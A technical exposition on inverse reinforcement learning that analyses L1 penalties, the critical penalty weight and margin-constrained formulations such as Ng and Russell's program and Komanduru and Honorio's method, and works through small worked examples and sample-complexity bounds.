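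With the squared penalty, the best table is (−2, −1, 3)/(2λ) when λ is at least 1.5, which keeps the table within the bound. At λ = 1,000 the answer is (−0.001, −0.0005, 0.0015). It never reaches zero, because halving a small reward halves its margins but divides its squared norm by four, so a small enough reward always has a positive score. All the answers in this range are multiples of one another and describe the same preferences as (0, 1, 5), so raising λ from 1.5 to 1,000 only rescales the rewards and does no selecting.

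### The critical penalty weight

The critical penalty weight λ0 is the value above which the program returns the all-zero reward. Write M(R) for the total margin of a reward table. A feasible reward beats zero when M(R) − λ‖R‖₁ is positive, which is the same as saying that M(R)/‖R‖₁ is greater than λ. Some non-zero reward therefore wins exactly when λ is below

λ0 = the largest value of M(R)/‖R‖₁ over all non-zero rewards in the feasible set.

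λ0 is the largest ratio of total margin M(R) to L1 norm among feasible rewards. Scaling a reward leaves this ratio unchanged, so λ0 does not depend on Rmax. On the three-state line, M(R) is at most 2|R₁| + |R₂| + 3|R₃|, which is at most three times the L1 norm. The rewards (0, 0, r) with r > 0 are the only ones that reach this limit, so λ0 is 3.

The value depends heavily on the world. If the line has N states and the discount factor is γ, the margins add up to 2(V_N − V₁), and

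λ0 = 2(1 − γᴺ⁻¹)/(1 − γ).

For ten states and γ = 0.9 this is about 12.3. Even an action that the demonstrator never uses can change λ0. If the agent on the three-state line can also stay put, the best alternative at state 2 is to stay, and at state 3 staying is as good as moving right. The total margin of (0, 0, 1) falls from 3 to 1.5, and λ0 falls with it. With λ = 2.5, the program finds the reward in state 3 when staying is not an option and finds none when it is, although the demonstrator behaves the same way in both cases. A value of λ that worked in one environment is therefore no guide to another unless one also knows how far it was below λ0.

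### Choosing λ just below the switch

Vaidyanath reports that Ng and Russell describe the switch as a phase transition, with R equal to zero above λ0 and "bounded away from 0" below it. This description follows from the scaling argument. Vaidyanath therefore advises that the best λ is just below λ0.

The advice is appealing because it replaces a free choice with a rule. The rule is to use the largest penalty weight that still leaves a nonzero reward. On the three-state line it gives (0, 0, 1), the reward most people would guess.

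It doesn't always give the reward with the fewest non-zero entries. Take the same line with a demonstrator that moves left from state 1 and right from states 2 and 3, so that it never leaves an end once it is there. Now V₁ = 2R₁, V₂ = R₂ + R₃ and V₃ = 2R₃, and the margins are

- state 1: 2R₁ − R₂ − R₃
- state 2: 2R₃ − 2R₁
- state 3: R₃ − R₂

The margins sum to 2R₃ − 2R₂, so λ0 is 2. The reward (0, −1, 0), which penalizes only the middle state, fits the behaviour with margins of 1, 0 and 1. But for every λ between 0 and 2, the program returns (0, −1, 1), which has two non-zero entries and margins of 0, 2 and 2.

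Both rewards have a total margin of 2 per unit of L1 norm, so their ratios are tied near the switch. The score is this ratio minus λ, multiplied by the L1 norm, so when the ratio exceeds λ, the reward with the larger norm scores higher. Rmax limits each entry separately, so a table with two nonzero entries can have a larger norm than a table with one. One would expect exact ties like this in symmetrical worlds such as grids, where the rule can return a table with more nonzero entries than the behaviour requires.

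### A formula for the switch

Zhu and colleagues prove that the switch exists and give a formula for a value they call λmax. They state the problem as minimising J(R) + λ‖R‖₁, where J is the negative of the total margin, and they use subgradients. A subgradient of J at zero is a vector z such that z·R ≤ J(R) for every R. A smooth function has only one, its gradient, but J has several when an agent has several alternative actions, because the alternatives tie at R = 0 and each way of choosing a "next-best" action gives a different slope.

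Suppose z is a subgradient of J at zero. Then for any reward R,

J(R) + λ‖R‖₁ ≥ z·R + λ‖R‖₁ ≥ (λ − ‖z‖∞)‖R‖₁,

where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of z. The second step holds because z·R can't be more negative than −‖z‖∞ times the L1 norm of R. If λ is at least ‖z‖∞, the right-hand side is never negative, so no reward does better than zero, which scores 0 and is always feasible. Choosing the subgradient that makes this requirement weakest gives

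λmax = the smallest ‖z‖∞ among all subgradients z of J at zero.

On the original line, J is the linear function 2R₁ + R₂ − 3R₃. Its only subgradient is (2, 1, −3), so λmax is 3, which matches λ0.

Because staying put is an option, the minimum at states 2 and 3 is taken over two alternatives, moving left and staying. Either could be the next-best action at each state, which makes four combinations.

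| Alternative at state 2 | Alternative at state 3 | Subgradient of J | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | (2, 1, −3) | 3 |
| left | stay | (2, 0, −2) | 2 |
| stay | left | (1, 1.5, −2.5) | 2.5 |
| stay | stay | (1, 0.5, −1.5) | 1.5 |

Mixtures of these vectors are also subgradients, but none has a largest entry below 1.5. So λmax is 1.5, which again equals λ0.

λ0 can't exceed λmax but can be much smaller. The proof uses only the fact that the feasible set contains zero, so the formula for λmax doesn't include the optimality condition. In effect, λmax is the largest ratio of total margin to L1 norm among all rewards, including those under which the demonstrator would be making mistakes, while λ0 is the largest ratio among feasible rewards.

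The two-state world from the previous section, where an attempt to leave state 2 succeeds one time in four, is an extreme case. The total margin is 1.5R₁ − 1.5R₂, so λmax is 1.5. But only constant rewards are feasible, so λ0 is 0. A user who set λ to 1.4, just below λmax, would expect a non-zero reward but get zero. Lowering λ would not help, because every positive λ gives zero reward.

Zhu and colleagues claim only that zero is optimal when λ is at least λmax, which is correct. But their term "critical value" suggests that λmax is the exact point of the switch, which it need not be. The corrected formula includes a multiplier for each optimality constraint, which lets one subtract any non-negative multiple of the constraint's coefficients from z before measuring its largest entry. In the two-state world, z is (−1.5, 1.5) and the constraint at state 2 has coefficients (−0.5, 0.5). Subtracting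 three times these coefficients from z leaves (0, 0), so the true λ0 is 0.

### Finding the switch by bisection

In practice, Zhu and colleagues recommend searching for the switch instead of calculating it. Their code starts with a lower and an upper limit for λ, which the user supplies, and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the program with λ halfway between the limits.
2. If the best score is within one millionth of zero, treat the answer as the zero reward and make this λ the new upper limit.
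3. Otherwise, stop if the limits are already close enough together. If they aren't, make this λ the new lower limit.

On the three-state line, with limits of 0 and 4 and a tolerance of 0.1, the code tries 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75, 2.875, 2.9375 and 2.96875, then returns (0, 0, 1). Seven linear programs of this size take almost no time to solve. For larger problems, declaring λ as a parameter lets CVXPY reuse most of its preparation from one round to the next.

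Each round of the search solves the full program, including the optimality condition, so the search finds λ0 and avoids the gap in the formula. The formula is still useful for setting the upper limit, since λ0 is never above λmax.

The code loops forever in worlds where only constant rewards fit. It stops only after finding a non-zero score, but in such a world the score is zero at every λ, so the upper limit keeps moving down. The same happens if the user's lower limit is above λ0. A cap on the number of rounds would fix this, and reaching the cap would suggest one of these two cases.

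The tuning code also requires every reward entry to be at least zero, while the main program lets each entry range from −Rmax to Rmax. This difference is less visible but matters more for the answer. On the three-state line, the first two stages of the path depend on negative rewards in states 1 and 2. Without them, the program returns (0, 0, 1) for every λ from 0 up to 3, and zero for larger λ.

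Requiring non-negative rewards does not rule out demonstrators who are avoiding something, because adding a constant to every entry can make any reward non-negative without changing its preferences. However, the requirement changes the L1 norm of each set of preferences. When negative entries are allowed, "as far right as possible" can be written as (−1, 0, 1), which scores 5 − 2λ and wins for λ between 1 and 2. With non-negative entries, its best form is (0, 0.5, 1), which scores 2.5 − 1.5λ and loses to (0, 0, 1) at every λ below 3, so the choice between the two goals depends on the sign convention.

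The convention can also move the switch. For the demonstrator that stays at whichever end it reaches, the non-negative program returns (0.5, 0, 1) for λ between 0 and 4/3 and zero above that, whereas the switch was at 2 when negative entries were allowed. A λ tuned to lie just below the switch in one program may therefore not lie just below it in the other.

### The experiments of Zhu and colleagues

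Zhu and colleagues ran each of their two grid experiments with a single value of λ, using 2 for the 16×16 grid and 0.5 for the 48×48 grid with moving rewards. Their note doesn't give the critical penalty weight for either grid, so we can't tell whether these values are near it or far below it. The experiments show that the program can work at some λ, but not how much the result depends on the choice of λ.

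The measures they report, matched actions and cosine similarity, wouldn't answer that question anyway. On the three-state line, each of the three non-zero tables on the path has three positive margins, so the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one under each table. Every λ below 3 would therefore score 100% on matched actions.

Cosine similarity varies with λ, but it can be misleading. Suppose the intended reward is (0, 1, 2), so the demonstrator wants to be as far right as possible.

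| λ | Reward returned | Cosine similarity with (0, 1, 2) | Same preferences as the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 0.26 | no |
| 1 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0.63 | yes |
| 2 to 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.89 | no |

The table with the highest cosine similarity has the wrong preferences. The table with the right preferences, up to an added constant, scores 0.63, so anyone who tuned λ by cosine similarity would miss it.

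The second experiment tested only whether the largest inferred reward fell on the target's square, and it did in all 48 stretches of the recording. Each stretch is a separate linear program with its own critical penalty weight. An all-zero answer would not have picked out a location, so λ = 0.5 was presumably below the critical weight in all 48. But a table doesn't have to be sparse to pass this test. On the three-state line, state 3 has the largest entry at every λ below 3, including λ = 0, so the line would pass the same test with no penalty.

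Their handling of each stretch probably also made λ easier to choose. They cut the transition matrices down to the squares the snake visited in that stretch and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If an action led only to unvisited squares, they treated it as leaving the snake in place. Each program then covers a short route to a single target, and a reward in one square is a natural explanation for such a route.

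### What λ trades against sparsity

In regression, the penalty weight λ trades sparsity against fit, measured by prediction error. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero coefficients but predicts the data at hand less well, and the user can look for the λ that best predicts new data. A formula can also set the penalty. *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses the lasso to find the parts of a state that matter for reward, uses a rule due to Belloni and Chernozhukov. The rule multiplies an estimate of the noise in the outcomes by a high quantile of the largest correlation that noise alone could produce, so the penalty is just large enough to suppress patterns that noise could have created. The noise estimate starts from the spread of the outcomes, and a first lasso fit then refines it.

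Neither fit to the demonstration nor measured noise can guide the choice of λ in Ng and Russell's tabular program. The program imposes optimality as a constraint, as The Gradient also presents it, so every solution explains the demonstration completely, whatever λ is. The demonstrator's policy is given exactly, so there is no noise to measure. In the line example, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers the total margin from 6 to 3 but doesn't change the predictions. λ trades margin against sparsity, and the preference for large margins is itself an assumption.

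Some methods drop the constraint and only require the learner to match the demonstrator's feature expectations approximately. λ can then act as a tolerance on the mismatch, and sampling error gives some guidance on its size. Komanduru and Honorio avoid λ by fixing the margin in advance and minimising the L1 norm. Neither approach provides a way to choose λ for the program from 2000.

### Whether the sparsest answer is justified

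The sources give little reason to prefer the sparsest non-zero reward. The abstract of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* mentions "natural heuristics". The Brown University lecture introduces the L1 term by saying that one may want a sparse reward. Zhu and colleagues put "simplest" in quotation marks when they describe the answer near λmax, and present their analysis as useful to someone who already wants the sparsest reward. The Gradient comes closest to an argument when it compares the penalty with regularisation in supervised learning. But there the penalty is justified because it reduces errors on new data, and a program with an exact policy makes no such errors in the environment where it learned.

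A better defence would be that real agents tend to care about only a few states, so among rewards that fit equally well, a sparse one is more likely to be right. This assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot or a maze but doubtful for a driver, who cares to some degree about almost everything on the road. Even where it holds, it supports preferring sparse rewards in general but gives little guidance on λ. Setting λ just below λ0 requires the much stronger assumption that the reward with the most total margin per unit of L1 norm is the likely one.

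That ratio depends on how the modeller draws the state space. Add three entrance states to the three-state line. From each of them, moving right leads to state 2 and moving left leads to state 1, and no move leads back to them. The demonstrator moves right there too. Each entrance adds another V₂ − V₁ to the total margin, which becomes

−5R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 4.5R₃.

The rewards of the entrances affect no choice, so the penalty keeps them at zero. λ0 is now 5, and for λ between 4.5 and 5 the program returns a single reward of −1 in state 1. The reward selected by the rule now implies that the demonstrator wants to leave state 1 and doesn't care whether it ends up in state 2 or state 3, whereas without the entrances it implied that the demonstrator wanted to reach state 3. The sum of margins gives every state equal weight, however rarely the demonstrator visits it, so adding three states changed the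 answer even though the demonstrator's behaviour in the original three stayed the same.

On this evidence, choosing the sparsest non-zero answer is a convention. It is sensible for someone who wants a short description of the behaviour, and it has the advantage of being reproducible. But it is a poor basis for deciding what an agent should do in a different environment, where the difference between "reach state 3" and "leave state 1" starts to matter.

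A user with that second purpose would do better to compute the whole path, remove the constant shifts, and count the distinct sets of preferences that remain. Computing the path takes only a handful of linear programs. The original line has two such sets, and watching the demonstrator with state 3 closed off could distinguish them.

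## What excludes the zero reward and constant rewards

An L1 penalty can only favour the zero reward, because that reward has an L1 norm of 0 and every other reward has a larger one. Lecturers sometimes credit the penalty with excluding the zero reward. In *Lecture6 IRL*, a set of university slides, Martin points out that R = 0 satisfies Ng and Russell's constraints, then lists regularisation among the "heuristics to get rid of degenerate solutions", together with the margin term and the limit on the largest reward. The slides from Brown University correctly present the penalty only as a way to get a sparse reward.

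### Removing one component at a time

In Ng and Russell's linear program, the margin term excludes the zero reward, but only while λ is below the critical penalty weight λ0. If the margin term is removed, the solution is the zero reward. With the margin term and no penalty, the solution is nonzero. On the three-state line with Rmax = 1, for example, the reward (−1, −1, 1) scores 6 and zero scores 0.

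Counting non-zero entries instead of adding up their sizes would not help, because the zero reward has none.

The penalty does exclude non-zero constant rewards, though not usefully. In the two-state world where the demonstrator always stays put, only constant rewards fit. With λ = 0 they all score 0, so a solver may return any of them, such as (0.7, 0.7). With any positive λ, (0, 0) scores best. That answer is no more informative about the demonstrator, although a user is more likely to recognise it as a failure.

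Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that behaviour alone can never exclude the zero reward, even if the learner watches the same agent in many environments. An agent with zero reward may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with a goal would. An algorithm that always recognised the zero-reward agent would therefore misidentify some agents that do have goals. Their definition of success lets an algorithm return anything when the true reward is constant. (Likelihood models avoid this problem because they assume that an agent with zero reward acts at random.) By Amin and Singh's argument, the margin term assumes that the demonstrator has a goal, which the demonstration cannot confirm.

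### Constant rewards have no margin

A constant reward gives every state the same value, so its margins are all zero, as Amin and Singh also prove. Any formulation that requires a positive margin therefore excludes every constant reward, including zero. A formulation that only fixes the size of the reward may not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* restricts rewards to the simplex, where the entries are non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes zero but allows the uniform reward, which fits every demonstrator. On the three-state line, the uniform reward is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the nearly uniform (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) is also allowed. The restriction suits the paper's purpose, which is to fix the scale on which it measures a demonstrator's suboptimality, but it isn't enough to exclude trivial rewards. Adding an L1 penalty would not help, because every reward in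 the simplex has an L1 norm of exactly 1.

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* adds a linear normalisation constraint to avoid trivial solutions. On the three-state line, a similar constraint would require a total margin of 1, which no constant reward can have. Minimising the L1 norm under that constraint gives the reward (0, 0, 1/3), which represents the same preferences as the reward from Ng and Russell's program just below λ0.

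Economists' models of choice use other normalisations, but these don't carry over to Ng and Russell's reward table. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers two common ones, which either fix the reward of a reference action in every state or make the rewards of all the actions in a state add up to zero. Both suit rewards that depend on the action. In Ng and Russell's table, all the actions in a state share one reward, so making those rewards add up to zero would force every entry to zero.

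### The penalty makes the typical state neutral

Adding a constant c to every entry of R does not change the margins, so the L1 penalty alone determines which of the shifted tables R + c a program selects. Raising c slightly moves every positive entry further from zero and every negative entry closer to it, so the norm Σ|Rᵢ + c| is smallest when as many entries lie above zero as below, meaning the median entry is zero. With an even number of states, any c that puts zero between the two middle entries minimizes the norm.

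The reference point depends on the measure of size. Minimising the squared L2 norm makes the mean entry zero, and minimising the L-infinity norm puts zero halfway between the smallest and largest entries. Amin and Singh shift and scale a reward so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1. Suppose a demonstrator avoids one pit among ten otherwise equal states. The median rule gives −1 in the pit and 0 elsewhere, with one non-zero entry. Amin and Singh's form gives 0 in the pit and 1 in the other nine states.

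This explains much of the penalty's reputation for sparsity. If more than half the states have the same reward, the median rule sets all of those rewards to zero, but it guarantees at most one zero if all the rewards differ.

The result does not always hold for Ng and Russell's program, because the bound on rewards can rule out the shift. On the three-state line with λ below 1, the program returns (−1, −1, 1), whose median is −1. Adding 1 to every entry would lower the L1 norm from 3 to 2, but it would raise the reward in state 3 to 2, which exceeds the bound.

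The choice of reference point also makes the signs in a reward table hard to interpret. If the pit took up six of the ten states instead of one, the median rule would assign a reward of 0 to the pit states and 1 to the four safe states. The demonstrator's preferences would be the same, but a reader of the table would now see an agent seeking a benefit rather than avoiding a harm.

Usually this affects only how people read the rewards. It matters more if a designer later gives the agent an option outside the table, such as stopping for good with a value of 0. Under (0, 0, 1), the three states of the line are worth 0.5, 1 and 2, so the agent carries on. Under (−1, −1, 0), the same table with 1 subtracted from each entry, they are worth −1.5, −1 and 0, so an agent in state 1 or 2 stops at once. The demonstration gives no reason to prefer either table. The L1 penalty is lower for the first because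 most states on the line happen to have the same reward, which that table sets to 0.

### A constraint on every margin

Komanduru and Honorio replace Ng and Russell's objective with a simpler program:

minimise ‖R‖₁

subject to F·R ≥ 1 for every state and every action other than the demonstrator's.

F is the list of coefficients in one margin inequality, such as (−1, 0.5, 0.5) for state 1 of the line. The program has neither λ nor Rmax. The required margin of 1 is arbitrary, since replacing it with 10 would multiply the answer by 10. The zero reward and constant rewards fail the constraints because their margins are 0. Komanduru and Honorio also say that the constraints, rather than the norm, rule out R = 0.

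They call this a one-class support vector machine with an L1 norm. A support vector machine separates two groups of points with a plane placed as far from the points as possible. Here the points are the lists F, and the plane has to separate all of them from the origin. Standard versions often allow a few points on the wrong side, with a penalty, but this one allows none.

The strict constraints can rule out the intended reward. On the line, the reward (−1, 0, 0) describes a demonstrator that only wants to leave state 1. Its margin at state 3 is 0 however much we scale it up, so the program can never return it. Duplicate actions leave the program with no solution at all. If the agent on the line can also stay put, then staying and moving right have the same effect in state 3, so F is zero for that pair and the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 1. Komanduru and Honorio assume that no F is zero, but the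 assumption easily fails in grids, where a demonstrator that waits in a corner by pushing against one wall could just as well have pushed against the other. A user would have to find and delete such constraints before solving the program.

### Which problems the program can solve

Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three regimes by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points F. The program has a solution only if the origin lies outside the hull. They exclude problems with the origin on the boundary because the learner knows the demonstrator's policy but must estimate the transition probabilities from samples. A small estimation error can turn a boundary problem into one with strictly positive margins or one that no useful reward solves, so no finite number of samples is enough to tell these cases apart.

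They measure the distance from this boundary with a number β. A problem is β-strictly separable if some reward R* satisfies

‖R*‖₁ = 1 and F·R* ≥ β > 0 for every F.

β is a margin that the demonstrator can have at every state, per unit of L1 norm. The largest β is one divided by the program's minimum L1 norm, because scaling R* up by 1/β brings its smallest margin to 1. Solving the program therefore gives the largest β when the transition probabilities are exact. Ng and Russell's critical penalty weight is a similar ratio, but it uses the total margin instead of the smallest.

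### Why a small norm protects against estimation error

Let F̂ be the estimate of F, and let ε be the largest error in any entry of any F̂. Let R̂ be the reward the program returns with F̂ in place of F. Komanduru and Honorio prove that if ε is at most β/2, the demonstrator's policy is optimal for R̂ under the true transition probabilities.

The proof twice uses a form of Hölder's inequality: x·y is at most the largest absolute entry of x times the L1 norm of y.

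1. The true margins of R̂ differ from the estimated ones by (F − F̂)·R̂, which is at most ε‖R̂‖₁ in size. The estimated margins are at least 1, so the true margins are at least 1 − ε‖R̂‖₁.
2. To limit ‖R̂‖₁, scale R* up by 1/(β − ε). Its true margins are then at least β/(β − ε), and its norm is 1/(β − ε). By Hölder's inequality its estimated margins are at least (β − ε)/(β − ε) = 1, so it satisfies the constraints of the estimated problem.
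3. R̂ has the smallest norm of all rewards that satisfy those constraints. Therefore ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε), and the true margins of R̂ are at least 1 − ε/(β − ε). This is non-negative exactly when ε ≤ β/2.

On the three-state line β is 2/3, so the method tolerates an error of 1/3 in every coefficient.

The argument uses the L1 norm only as a measure of size, so a reward spread over every state gets the same guarantee as one with a single non-zero entry if their norms are equal. Komanduru and Honorio say that the norm in their program both promotes sparsity and supports the sample bound, but the proof concerns only the sample bound.

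A conference referee called Komanduru and Honorio's paper technically sound but wanted to see how its theorems affect other algorithms. The first step of the proof partly answers this. It shows that, for any reward from any method, the true margin is at least the estimated margin minus ε‖R‖₁. Ng and Russell's program allows estimated margins of 0, and for those the inequality does not guarantee a positive true margin.

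That step also gives a check that doesn't require knowing β. If the returned reward's norm is below 1/ε, all its true margins are positive. Komanduru and Honorio recommend this check, with ε calculated from the number of samples, for practical problems where users can't tell in advance whether β is positive.

### How many samples the guarantee requires

The published theorem guarantees success with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m satisfies

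m ≥ (64 / αβ²) × [((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ).

There are n states and k actions, and d is the largest number of states that can follow any one state under one action. The probability of reaching each state from the start in one step is at least α. Each transition probability is accurate to within η once m is at least (4/αη²) log(4nk/δ). An error of η in the transition probabilities causes an error of at most 2η((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)² in F, because errors compound over future steps. Setting this bound equal to β/2 gives the theorem.

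In one experiment, n = k = 5, γ = 0.1 and β is about 0.0032. Any state can follow any other, so d = 5. With δ = 0.1, the three factors are 6.25 million divided by α, 2.99 and 6.91, and their product is about 1.3 × 10⁸ divided by α. The five states share the probability of the first step, so α is at most 1/5. The theorem therefore requires at least 640 million samples to guarantee a 90% chance of success, which means estimating every transition probability to within about 0.0005.

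The discount factor of 0.1 makes this an easy case, since a reward two steps away counts for only 1% of its value. With γ = 0.9 and the same β, the requirement would be about 70,000 times larger.

The published theorem has d where a first version had n. This improves the bound for grids, where d stays small however many states there are, but it doesn't remove the dependence on n. If each of the n states must have a probability of at least α, then α is at most 1/n, so the bound still grows with n. And if a single action must be able to lead from the starting state to every other state, that state's row has n non-zero entries, so d equals n. A small d is compatible with reaching every state in this way only if the "start" is a random draw of the first state, as in the experiments.

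Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a minimum sample size, which helps show how much of the 2019 theorem's requirement is necessary. They construct a family of two-action problems. The demonstrator's action leads to every state with equal probability in all of them, and only the alternative action varies. Each problem has a reward that explains the demonstrator's policy in that problem and in no other. A learner with too few samples can't tell which problem it faces, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a minimum sample size. For n = 7 and β = 0.0032, their formula implies at least a 50% chance of error with about 370 samples or fewer. The 2019 theorem's guarantee requires more than a billion samples in a world of that size, and the number needed for a typical problem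 could lie almost anywhere in between.

### The comparison with Ng and Russell's program

Komanduru and Honorio tested both programs on 30 randomly generated worlds with five states and five actions, and on 30 with seven of each. They estimated the transition probabilities from samples, gave both programs the same estimates, and checked whether the resulting reward satisfied F·R̂ ≥ 0 under the true probabilities. The support vector program's success rate rose to 100% as the number of samples grew, while Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often. On the seven-state worlds, the researchers also tested multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and a method based on Gaussian processes, all of which did worse than the support vector program.

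The zero reward, like any constant reward, would pass this test every time, even with no samples. Always returning zero would have matched or beaten every method in the comparison. Ng and Russell's program returns zero whenever λ is large enough, so choosing a uselessly large λ could have raised its score to 100%. Komanduru and Honorio don't report which λ or Rmax they used, but the failures they recorded came from non-zero rewards.

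Those failures most likely occur because Ng and Russell's program allows ties. For the demonstrator that stays at whichever end of the line it reaches, the program returns (0, −1, 1), with a margin of exactly 0 at state 1. If the transition probabilities are estimates, a margin that appears to be 0 is about as likely to be slightly negative as slightly positive. More samples reduce the error but don't make its sign more reliable. Komanduru and Honorio's program returns (0, −1.5, 0.5) for the same demonstrator, with margins of 1, 1 and 2, and small errors can't make any of them negative.

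If this is right, the margin constraint explains the result and the L1 norm may have contributed little. The experiment can't separate the two because it changed both the constraint and the objective. A version with the same constraint and a squared L2 norm would have helped to separate them. The test also suits the support vector program better than the other methods, some of which aim to match the value of the demonstrator's behaviour rather than its choice in every state. Komanduru and Honorio defend the test because they want to reproduce the policy. That is a reasonable aim, but it implies that a reward that makes every policy optimal ought to fail the test.

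A strict test, F·R̂ > 0, would fix this and require little more. The theorem already implies a stronger result: an error of at most β/3 guarantees true margins of at least 0.5. By the bound, this takes 2.25 times as many samples as the basic guarantee.

The 2021 paper repeated the comparison with a similar success measure. Every method succeeded in fewer than half the trials when the number of samples was near or below the new lower bound. That supports the bound for methods that return a non-trivial reward, but the bound can't hold for the original test, because the zero reward passes that test without any data.

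### The smallest norm can miss both the goal and the sparsest reward

The theorem guarantees that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the returned reward. It doesn't guarantee that the reward is the intended one, even with unlimited data. On the three-state line with exact transition probabilities, the program is to minimise |R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃| subject to

- −R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃ ≥ 1
- −R₁ − 0.5R₂ + 1.5R₃ ≥ 1
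- R₃ − R₂ ≥ 1

The second constraint follows from the other two. Every reward with margins p at state 1 and q at state 3 has the form (c − p + q/2, c, c + q), and the norm is smallest when p = q = 1 and c = 0. This gives the reward (−0.5, 0, 1), which has margins of 1, 2 and 1 and a norm of 1.5.

Suppose the intended reward is (0, 0, 1), so the demonstrator cares only about reaching state 3. If state 3 is closed off, the demonstrator has no reason to prefer state 2 to state 1, but an agent trained on the program's reward, (−0.5, 0, 1), prefers state 2. The program's reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly but gets this preference wrong.

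The L1 solution is also not the sparsest reward that meets the constraints. Scaled to meet them, the intended reward becomes (0, 0, 2), which has one non-zero entry and a norm of 2. A reward in state 3 adds only half its size to the margin at state 1, so it has to be 2 for that margin to reach 1. This gives state 3 a margin of 2, which is more than the constraints require. Using a smaller reward in state 3 and a small negative reward in state 1 meets the constraints with a lower total size, which is what the L1 norm measures, so the solution has an extra non-zero entry.

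This gap grows with distance from the goal. On a line of ten states with γ = 0.5, a single reward in state 10 must be 256 to give state 1 a margin of 1, because discounting halves its effect at every step. The following table meets all the constraints with a norm of only 7:

(−1.5, −0.5, −1, 0, −0.5, 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5, 1.5).

This reward table has eight non-zero entries. Other tables may have a smaller norm, but the single reward in state 10 is not the minimum. So even for a simple sparse goal, a destination at the end of a corridor, minimising the L1 norm produces a reward that rises unevenly along the corridor.

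The cause is that the program requires every mistake to reduce the return by at least the same margin, one unit. For an agent with one distant goal, a mistake far from the goal reduces the return much less than a mistake near it, so the program has to place rewards along the way to meet the margin. In compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, minimizing the L1 norm does find the sparsest solution under known conditions. Komanduru and Honorio cite that field for its assumptions about separation from zero but don't claim any such recovery result.

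### Continuous states

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, extend the program to states that are numbers between −1 and 1. They write the reward and the transition probabilities as weighted sums of basis functions, for instance sines and cosines of increasing frequency. The unknowns are then the coefficients of the reward, and the algorithm has four steps:

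1. Sample transitions for each action and estimate the first k coefficients of the transition probabilities in each direction, a k × k table.
2. Calculate from these tables how each reward coefficient affects the margins.
3. Choose a grid of states so that every state lies within a distance c of a grid point.
4. Minimise the L1 norm of the reward coefficients, subject to a margin of at least 1 at every grid point.

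A grid with c = 0.05 needs 40 points, so with three actions the linear program has 80 margin constraints.

The proof follows the finite case but must also bound how far margins can fall between grid points. If margins change by at most ρ per unit of distance for a reward of norm 1, they fall by at most cρ, and the permitted error shrinks from β/2 to (β − cρ)/2. A coarser grid therefore leaves less tolerance for sampling error, and none if cρ reaches β. The required number of samples grows roughly as k² log k / (β − cρ)².

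Dexter and colleagues ran 240 trials in their main experiment, using randomly generated polynomial transition functions, and found the predicted relation between failure probability, sample size and k. The experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions, though. With γ = 0.7, the theorem requires a certain measure of the transition coefficients to be below about 0.71, and their stated value is 1.45. The results therefore suggest that the relation also holds outside the conditions covered by the proof.

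The margin constraint again excludes the zero reward and constant rewards, but the reference point changes because the L1 norm now applies to the coefficients of the sines and cosines. One of these functions, the cosine of frequency zero, is constant. With exact transition probabilities, its coefficient has no effect on any margin, so minimising the norm sets it to zero. All the other basis functions average to zero over the interval, so the mean reward is zero instead of the median, and a different state is neutral.

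This basis also represents a reward that oscillates once across the whole interval with one coefficient, but needs many for a reward confined to a small target region, so it is a poor choice for a user who expects a single destination. Dexter and colleagues suggest that particular bases may suit particular tasks, much as wavelets suit audio and video. For states with several dimensions, the work required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, unless they fall into small groups that move independently. Each group can then be solved separately and the rewards added together.

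The next table shows which component of each formulation excludes the zero reward and constant rewards. A near-zero reward is one that fits the behaviour but is negligibly small, such as (0, 0, 0.001).

| Formulation | Zero reward | Non-zero constants | Near-zero rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality condition and L1 penalty only | nothing; the penalty selects it | the penalty, in favour of zero | the penalty, in favour of zero |
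| Ng and Russell's linear program | the margin term, if λ is below λ0 | the margin term, if λ is below λ0; otherwise the penalty, in favour of zero | the margin term, which pushes the reward up to Rmax if λ is below λ0 |
| Komanduru and Honorio | the constraint that every margin is at least 1 | the same constraint | the same constraint |
| Dexter and colleagues | the margin constraint at the grid points | the same constraint | the same constraint |
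| Rewards restricted to the simplex | the requirement that entries add up to 1 | nothing excludes the uniform reward | the requirement that entries add up to 1 |

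## Penalising the weights of given features

Ng and Russell's L1 term applies to the reward table, so it cannot remove features from a linear reward, w·φ(s). A penalty on a norm of the weights w can, by holding individual weights at zero. A fixed limit on the norm mainly sets the scale of the weights.

### Limits on the size of the weights

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the true weights have an L1 norm of at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1 because each feature lies between 0 and 1. But their algorithm limits the L2 norm. As in Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm, each round adds a policy to compare with the demonstrator's and solves for new weights. Here, the new weights maximise the smallest margin by which the demonstrator outperforms any of these policies. The L2 limit turns the linear program into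 a quadratic one. It also removes the constraint region's corners on the axes, so a weight is zero only if the corresponding feature already matches the demonstrator's exactly.

The earlier example on the three-state line had one rival policy, which always moves left. Limiting each weight separately gave (−1, 1, 1), and limiting the L1 norm gave (−1, 0, 0). Limiting the L2 norm gives (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). These differ only in scale and by an added constant, so all three describe an agent that only wants to leave state 1.

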